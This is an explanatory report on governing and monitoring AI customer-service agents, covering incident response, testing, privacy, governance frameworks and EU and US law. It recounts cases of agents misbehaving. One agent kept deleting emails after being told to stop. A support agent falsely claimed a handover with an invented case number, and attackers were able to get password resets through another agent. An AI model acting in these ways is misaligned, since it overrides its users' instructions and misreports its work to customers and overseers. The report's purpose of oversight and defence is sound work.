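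An AI judge reading these conversations might have scored them highly, because the agent was polite and did what the person wanted. A simple rule would have been more useful: a reset link may go only to an address that was already on the account. Checking every action against this rule would have blocked the first attack, or at least raised an alarm in April.

Poor records also make repair harder. Meta counted users whose passwords the tool had reset, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts hackers had probably entered. According to SecurityWeek, some of those logins may have been by the real owners, so the true number of hacked accounts could be smaller. A company whose agent can change accounts should record how the agent verified the person's identity each time.

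### Responding to a failure

The retailer should agree on severity levels, possibly three, before it needs them, because people argue about definitions under pressure.

| Level | Examples | Immediate response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent discloses an address, misses a report of a fire, or pays attackers | Whoever finds it suspends the agent or revokes the permission involved | At once; owner, security and legal staff know within an hour |
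| Serious | The control chart sets off an alarm; customers get false confirmations | The owner restricts the agent, for example by sending all bundles to clerks | One working day |
| Minor | Clumsy replies; needless handovers | Developers add it to their list of fixes | Next version |

The level should depend on both the damage so far and how bad the failure could become. One disclosed address may be the first of hundreds, so the retailer should treat it as critical until someone shows it is isolated.

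**Stopping the agent.** Clerks, security staff and risk staff can all switch off the agent, but often they need only revoke one permission. If the agent is paying wrong amounts, the retailer can revoke the agent's permission to issue refunds and let it continue to answer questions and pass claims to clerks. This change has to be made in the payment system, because the agent may not obey an instruction to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Restoring the previous version may also be an option. After any of these staff stop the agent, it should be restarted only through the release process.

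**Preserving evidence.** Fixing the fault immediately may overwrite the evidence. Before developers start, someone should pause the automatic deletion of traces and copy the relevant ones, along with the payment logs from that time and the instructions, policy documents and permissions then in force. Access to the copy should be restricted because the names in it may have to stay unmasked. A written timeline of who knew what, and when, is also useful, especially if the law requires the company to report the incident.

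**Repairing the harm.** The retailer must look for everyone affected, because most will not complain. If the agent underpaid customers for kettles from discounted bundles, the retailer finds those customers in the traces, pays each one the difference without waiting for a claim and explains the mistake. If the agent disclosed someone's address, the retailer tells that person, who may need to take precautions. The incident stays open until these people have their money or explanation, even if the developers have already fixed the software.

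**Adding a regression test.** The team turns the failed conversation into a test case without the customer's details, and adds a few rewordings and a matching request that the agent ought to grant. Then it has to run the case often enough. Suppose the original fault appeared in one of every eight runs. An unrepaired agent would still complete eight runs without a fault 34% of the time:

(7/8)⁸ = 34%

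It takes 23 clean runs to bring this below 5%. The team should also ask why the existing tests missed the fault, since they may have overlooked a whole type of request.

### The privacy of customers and employees

Traces record what people bought, where they live and sometimes why they are upset. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to balance privacy against the detail that monitoring needs. Masking names helps, but times and details can still identify someone, for example if only one person in a small town returned a wheelchair cushion on a given day.

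The retailer can reduce the intrusion by having staff read fewer conversations. Rules can check every refund without anyone seeing the conversation, and clerks then open only the sampled and suspicious ones. The retailer could delete the full text of ordinary conversations after, say, 90 days, since most complaints arrive by then, and keep confirmed failures longer with personal details masked. Customers should know that staff may read what they write to the agent.

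Employees have less power to object to monitoring. The system that monitors the agent also records how fast each clerk works, how often she overrules the agent and how many planted errors she misses. The retailer should tell clerks that it plants errors and why, report results for the team, and show individual results only to the clerk concerned. If it used override rates in pay reviews, clerks would soon overrule the agent a little more often, and the rates would no longer reliably show how often they disagreed with it.

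Employees ask workplace agents about sick leave, pay and difficult managers, so an employee's manager should never review that employee's conversations. If staff think the company reads everything, they may switch to AI services on their personal accounts, which the company can't monitor. Participants in NIST's workshops already found such use hard to track.

### What monitoring misses

Failures that look like finished work are the hardest to find. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how video creator Daniel Fisk Bennett spent days in April 2026 trying to get Facebook's support agent to pass his request to a person. The agent finally said it had done so and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, it admitted that it had invented the number and created no ticket. A dashboard could have counted this conversation as a successful handover.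 The retailer can detect such inventions by checking that every case number its agent gives out exists in the clerks' queue.

Checks against company documents fail when the documents are wrong. Mitchell also describes a mistake at Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription. One customer received an email with a typo that doubled the price per roll. The customer questioned it, and the company's agent confirmed the wrong price. A judge that compared the reply with the email would have rated it well supported, because only a comparison with the price list would have revealed the error. The company shut the agent down and sent the customer a correction.

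Failures are harder still to detect when there is no record to check the work against. If another of the retailer's agents summarises supplier contracts and leaves out a penalty clause, the summary will read well and the manager will approve it. Rules won't detect the omission and the manager will have no reason to complain, so nobody will know until the supplier sends a bill. The only dependable check is to have someone read a few of the contracts in full and write down the important points before seeing the agent's summary.

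The retailer also fails to notice customers who give up. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Each month, the retailer could instead phone 50 randomly chosen customers a week or two after the agent closed their case, and ask whether the money arrived and whether they still had a problem. Fifty calls are too few to measure a 1% error rate, but they can uncover a kind of failure that doesn't appear in any of the retailer's records.

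## Integration with existing governance, standards and law

In a hypothetical month, the retailer's clerks review 2,000 randomly chosen refund decisions and find 14 mistakes. The developers can fix the causes, but they don't have the authority to decide whether the company should accept the losses, raise the agent's $100 limit or change its model supplier. The people who make those decisions will probably never read a trace, so the retailer needs a way to get test results to them. It can mostly use the committees, reviews and audits it already has.

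### The three lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. For the refund agent, these are the head of customer service, the developers and the clerks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, law, privacy and security, who set company-wide rules and challenge the first line's conclusions. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else manages risk properly and answers to the board rather than to the managers it examines.

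| Who | What they receive | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service, as product owner | Weekly error counts, failed cases, complaints | What to fix or restrict, and when to propose a release |
| Risk, legal, privacy and security staff | Full results for blocking measures, exceptions, changes in access | Whether to stop a release or challenge an exception |
| Executive committee | A monthly page on each high-risk agent | Acceptable losses, budgets, wider use |
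| Board | A quarterly summary and every critical incident | How much risk the company will take |
| Internal audit | Direct access to traces, tests and approvals | What to examine, and what to report to the board |

The monthly page could report about 70 wrong decisions in 10,000, costing $2,800 against the $4,000 limit. It also has to give the margin of error. With 14 mistakes in a sample of 2,000 decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.2%, so one month's sample can't show that the agent meets its 1% limit. Three such months, with 42 mistakes in 6,000 decisions, would narrow the range to 0.5% to 0.95%.

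Bad news tends to disappear as managers summarise it for the people above them. An executive who sees a green light beside "refund agent" won't learn that the agent gave one customer's address to another. Any failure with a pass mark of "none" should therefore reach the executive committee as an individual case, with a note of what the company did for the customer.

Executives also need to see the risks that agents share. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks' conventional models, recommends assessing the combined risk of models because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. If the retailer's refund, delivery and staff-help agents all use one supplier's model, a single update could break all three at once, even if each has passed its own tests.

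The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts with the knowledge, independence and influence to get things changed. A risk officer who can't interpret a trace, or whom the head of customer service can ignore, doesn't provide effective challenge. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. This helps smaller companies, which may not have the staff for a separate review department.

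### One piece of evidence for several reviews

A new agent can trigger a privacy assessment, a security review, a supplier check and, at a bank, a model-risk review. If each team sends its own questionnaire, the developers will describe the same data four times, probably with small differences. These facts can instead be recorded once in the agent's register entry, with links to the evidence.

| Existing process | What it needs to establish | Evidence it can reuse |
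|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Which personal data the agent reads, stores and could disclose | Access list, leak tests, deletion dates |
| Security | What the agent can change and how attackers could misuse it | Permissions, red-team results, blocked payments |
| Supplier management | Who provides the model and tools, and how they change | Contract, model version, tests after updates |
| Model risk | Whether the agent suits its purpose and stays within its limits | Pass marks, results with margins of error, monitoring |

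Reviewers can share evidence, but each has to reach a separate conclusion. Suppose testers pose as one customer and try to get another's address, and the order system refuses every request. This result may satisfy the security team, but the privacy officer may still object that the traces contain customers' addresses and that too many staff can read them.

The register is only useful if it is complete. To prevent agents from multiplying without oversight, IMDA recommends giving each one a unique identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and issuing all identities from a central system. The retailer can then check these identities against its register every month. Any identity missing from the register belongs to an agent that nobody has reviewed. This check misses agents that use an employee's login, so the retailer should forbid agents from doing so.

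Software can help with the cross-referencing. According to its entry in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools, the *RAI Toolkit*, an open-source product from 2026, links test and red-team results to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, duties under the EU AI Act and a risk list from MIT, and practitioners in finance, HR technology and consulting use it. However, the catalogue lists no use cases, and the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The retailer could start from the toolkit's links, but its lawyers should check each one, especially since the EU changed the Act in July 2026.

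### Three frameworks compared

Companies often organise this work around a published framework. The three below differ in what they cover and how specific they are about agents.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2023 | December 2023 | Version 1.5, May 2026, updated in June |
| Subject | Risks of any AI system | How an organisation manages its AI | Agents built on generative AI |
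| Main parts | Govern, map, measure, manage | Policy, roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audit, management review, improvement | Limit risks at the start, make people accountable, apply technical controls, help users act responsibly |
| Testing | Choose suitable measures, document the tests, involve people who did not develop the system | Decide what to measure, how and when, and keep the results | Test whole workflows, tool calls and compliance with policy, repeatedly and in realistic settings |
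| Status | Voluntary; no certificate | Voluntary; outside bodies can certify compliance | Voluntary; no certificate |

NIST's framework is the easiest to fit into an existing risk process because companies can adopt whichever parts they need. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter because a company that wants a certificate must meet all of its management requirements and justify applying or leaving out each listed control. Singapore's framework has the most practical advice on agents, such as protecting logs of failures from deletion and denying an action by default when no human approver is available. That framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law pointed out when the first version appeared in January 2026.

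These frameworks overlap, so the retailer doesn't need three separate programmes. It could use Singapore's framework to design its controls for agents and NIST's four functions to organise its risk reports, and seek ISO certification only if business customers ask for it.

A case study in the Singapore framework describes how MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, adapted its existing processes for agents. MSD sorts agents into five levels according to factors such as their permissions, data and amount of human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review. Those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels also need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't allow the higher levels of autonomy until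 that software is in place.

The case is evidence that a company can extend its existing reviews to cover agents. But it is MSD's own account and includes no failure rates, so it doesn't show whether these reviews catch dangerous agents.

### What a certificate leaves open

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that auditors found a company's management system met the standard. The certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks, but an agent's instructions may change every week.

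The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for refunds. A company could set its own limit of 5%, measure the rate carefully, review it every quarter and earn a certificate, even if its agent makes five times as many mistakes as the retailer would accept. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and may leave out the agent a buyer is interested in.

A buyer should therefore ask a certified supplier for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the supplier applies, then request test results for the current version of the agent. The certificate is still useful because a supplier with assigned responsibilities and regular internal audits is probably more likely to notice a problem and tell its customers. But the certificate can't replace tests with the retailer's own refund policy, and it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

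### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the definitions that determine a company's duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A retailer that builds and uses its own refund agent is both a provider and a deployer.

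The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. A refund agent for ordinary shopping is probably not one of them, but the Act's transparency rules still apply. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that these rules took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems in any risk class. As the agent's provider, the retailer must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A related duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply to certain existing systems on 2 December, so the retailer's lawyers should check whether it covers the agent's written replies.

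The retailer must also take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the July amendments replaced a stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Consumer and privacy laws apply whatever the agent's risk class. If the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, for example, EU data-protection law may require the retailer to notify the authorities within 72 hours.

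If the retailer buys an agent to rank job applicants, it will have many more duties, because hiring is a high-risk use. The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. The table summarises the Act's main duties for deployers of high-risk systems, as listed on the European Commission's page *Article 26*.

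| Subject | What the deployer must do | What the retailer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Use and data | Follow the provider's instructions; ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative | A check of the job descriptions and applicant data it supplies |
| Oversight | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system | Recruiters who have time to disagree with the agent |
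| Monitoring | Watch how the system operates; if it may present a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use | Alerts, and someone who can switch it off |
| Logs | Keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | A longer period than the 90 days suggested for refund conversations |
| Serious incidents | Immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | A contact list and a record of who knew what, and when |
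| People affected | Tell workers and applicants that the company uses the system | Clear notices before use |

Article 26 places no general duty on deployers to test a system before using it. The retailer should still test it, because the provider's tests may not cover the retailer's jobs or applicants.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that illegally rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could therefore cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. The Commission consulted on reporting guidance in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the amended timetable in 2026.

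A company can also take on new duties by changing how it uses an agent. Suppose the retailer buys an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, and a manager starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with much heavier obligations. The retailer should therefore fully review any new purpose, even if the code hasn't changed.

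### US banks and state laws

Bank regulators do not have detailed rules for AI agents, even though banks have checked their statistical models for many years. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, and the new version excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are new and changing quickly. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

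The exclusion can apply to only part of a service. If a bank's agent handles disputed card payments and consults a conventional fraud score, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. The bank has to use its general risk practices to decide how to control the agent.

Much of the guidance on banks' models would still work for an agent. The amount of checking should depend on how much the bank relies on a model and for what purpose. Banks should normally validate a model before first use. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell those affected about the model's limits and restrict it or watch it more closely. They should also compare its outputs with what actually happened. According to The Financial Express, the agencies said in April that they planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request wouldn't create any rules, but it may lead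 to some.

Recent US state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly bind the companies that develop the most powerful models. The retailer doesn't take on those companies' duties by using their models. The laws require developers to publish safety documents, which may be useful background when the retailer chooses a supplier. But these documents deal with catastrophic risks, so they won't help the retailer judge refund decisions.

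### From requirement to evidence

The retailer can combine its legal duties, contracts and internal rules in one table. This invented extract covers the refund agent.

| Requirement | Test or monitor | Evidence | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% wrong refund decisions (company policy) | Clerks check 500 random decisions a week | Labelled cases and the three-month error rate | Head of customer service | 15 January 2027 |
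| No more than $100 refunded on an order without a person's approval (company policy) | Testers request $140, as one payment and as two | The payment system's refusals | Head of payments | 1 February 2027 |
| No disclosure of another customer's data (privacy law) | Leak tests and automatic checks of live replies | Test results and incident records | Privacy officer | 1 February 2027 |
| Customers know they are dealing with AI (EU AI Act) | Staff open a conversation in every language and channel | Dated screenshots | Head of legal | 1 March 2027 |
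| Reports of dangerous products reach a person (company policy) | Testers send invented reports to a test copy | Time until a clerk opens each report | Product safety manager | 15 January 2027 |
| The supplier announces model changes (contract) | Software compares the model's name with the approved one | Alerts and the supplier's notices | Supplier manager | 31 March 2027 |

The review dates are deadlines. An incident, a change in the law or a new version of the agent should prompt an earlier review. Each row has one owner because a shared duty is easy to neglect.

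### Central and local ownership

A central AI team can apply the same standards everywhere, but it lacks each department's detailed knowledge, such as why refunds on discounted bundles go wrong. It can also become a bottleneck, which encourages departments to launch agents without telling it. If every department runs its own process, they may define serious failures differently, and nobody may know how many agents the company has.

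PwC Singapore, another company in IMDA's framework, divides responsibility for a group of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for responsible use, and a technology risk team advises on controls. A central unit builds the agents, monitors model changes and manages updates. Subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

The retailer could divide its work in a similar way. A central team would maintain the register, the test tools and the rules for assigning risk tiers. It would also set the limits that no department may relax, such as the ban on disclosing customer data. Customer service would write the refund requirements, supply test cases and pay for the clerks' reviews, which would give it more reason to keep its agent simple. If the two disagree about a release, the executive committee should decide and record its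 reasons.

### Supplier contracts and access to test results

Besides access to logs and notice of changes, the contract for a bought-in agent should cover what the supplier promises and discloses. IMDA recommends terms on security, performance and data protection, and disclosures about what the agent can do and how it handles data. If the supplier won't agree to them, the company can limit what the agent does, for example by denying it access to sensitive data.

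By default, MSD allows an agent built into a purchased product to act only inside that product. The supplier will have tested the agent there, but probably not in combination with MSD's other systems. This restriction is less convenient, since an agent in the sales software can't update the finance system, but MSD can allow connections one at a time after testing each one.

The contract should also specify who may see test results. A supplier may refuse to hand over the attack tests its agent failed, out of a reasonable concern that a leak would help criminals. It could instead let the retailer's security staff read them on the supplier's premises, or show them to an assessor both sides trust. The retailer needs at least the tested version, the number and type of cases, the failures and their severity, and what the supplier has fixed since. It also needs permission to show this to its auditors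 and regulators.

The retailer should limit access to results inside the company too, since only a few people need the details of an attack that still works. But nobody should be able to use confidentiality to hide the existence of a serious failure from the board.

### Paperwork or safety

Critics object that governance frameworks produce documents instead of safer systems. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had the same fear about responsible AI work in general. The objection has some merit, because a risk assessment can be thorough and signed but still wrong, and the people who wrote it may be too busy writing the next one to read any of the agent's conversations.

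*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that occasional audits based on documents can't keep pace with agents. It proposes a continuous chain that links a regulation to a specific claim, the risk, the control, the evidence and the audit, with the findings going back to management. For the refund agent, the claim could be that customers see only their own orders. The control would be the restriction in the order system, and the evidence would be a leak test that runs after every change. If the test failed, the company would know at once which claim it could no longer make.

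The evidence for their framework is weak. They compared 13 existing frameworks using a benchmark based on their own model of how assurance should work, so it is unsurprising that their framework reached the benchmark's "posture-ready" level. They also applied the framework to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, using Australian government guidelines. This shows that a company can follow the steps, but not that it would find more faults by doing so. Their method also reduces evidence to success or failure and combines the results into a status for the whole organisation so, as with any overall score, the retailer would have to keep the individual failures visible.

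*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between evidence and control. A log can prove that an agent sent a $75,000 payment without approval, but only a control can stop the payment. The framework scores agents on 12 dimensions, such as authority, memory and behaviour after a failure, and requires proof that the company checked an action's conditions before the action took effect. Its single author's summary mentions no trial, so the scores have no known relationship to how often agents cause harm. The distinction is still useful, and IMDA likewise recommends attempting forbidden actions to confirm that restrictions work. The retailer can do this in an afternoon by requesting a $140 refund.

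The retailer needs records to find the customers its agent underpaid and to work out which version was responsible. The problem is paperwork for requirements that nobody could fail. If the owner of a requirement can't describe a result that would violate it, the retailer should rewrite or drop it.

The retailer can test its review process the way it tests its clerks. Once a year, someone outside the team could use a test copy of the release system to submit a version with a known fault, such as one that sometimes confirms failed refunds. If every reviewer approves it, the company has found a weakness in its governance that writing another policy document would not have revealed.

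### Internal review and independent audit

Internal reviewers know the refund policy, can see every trace and are available when something changes. But they work for the company that wants to launch the agent, so they have more to lose by reporting bad news than outside auditors do. Customers or regulators may also find outside auditors more credible. However, the company usually pays these auditors and decides what they examine, and they may spend most of their time learning how the company handles refunds.

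How reviewers check an agent matters at least as much as who employs them. A colleague from another department who reruns the tests provides stronger evidence than an outside firm that reads policies and interviews managers. The Federal Reserve expects internal audit to judge the quality of a bank's model checks, generally without repeating them. For an agent, repeating a few checks is worthwhile because the reviews can all be complete and signed even when the work was careless.

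Suppose internal auditors randomly select 100 refund decisions that clerks have marked correct, and an experienced outsider finds five of them wrong. The true error rate among decisions marked correct could plausibly be between 1.6% and 11.3%. Even the lower figure exceeds the retailer's 1% limit, so the agent would fail even though every form was in order.

It would be sensible for the business to check the refund agent continuously, for risk staff to challenge it before each important release, and for internal auditors to review it yearly, including a sample like this one. An outside audit is worth paying for when mistakes could do more harm, for example before the retailer increases the limit from $100 to $500. The auditors should choose their own sample, have access to traces and failed tests, and send their report directly to the board.
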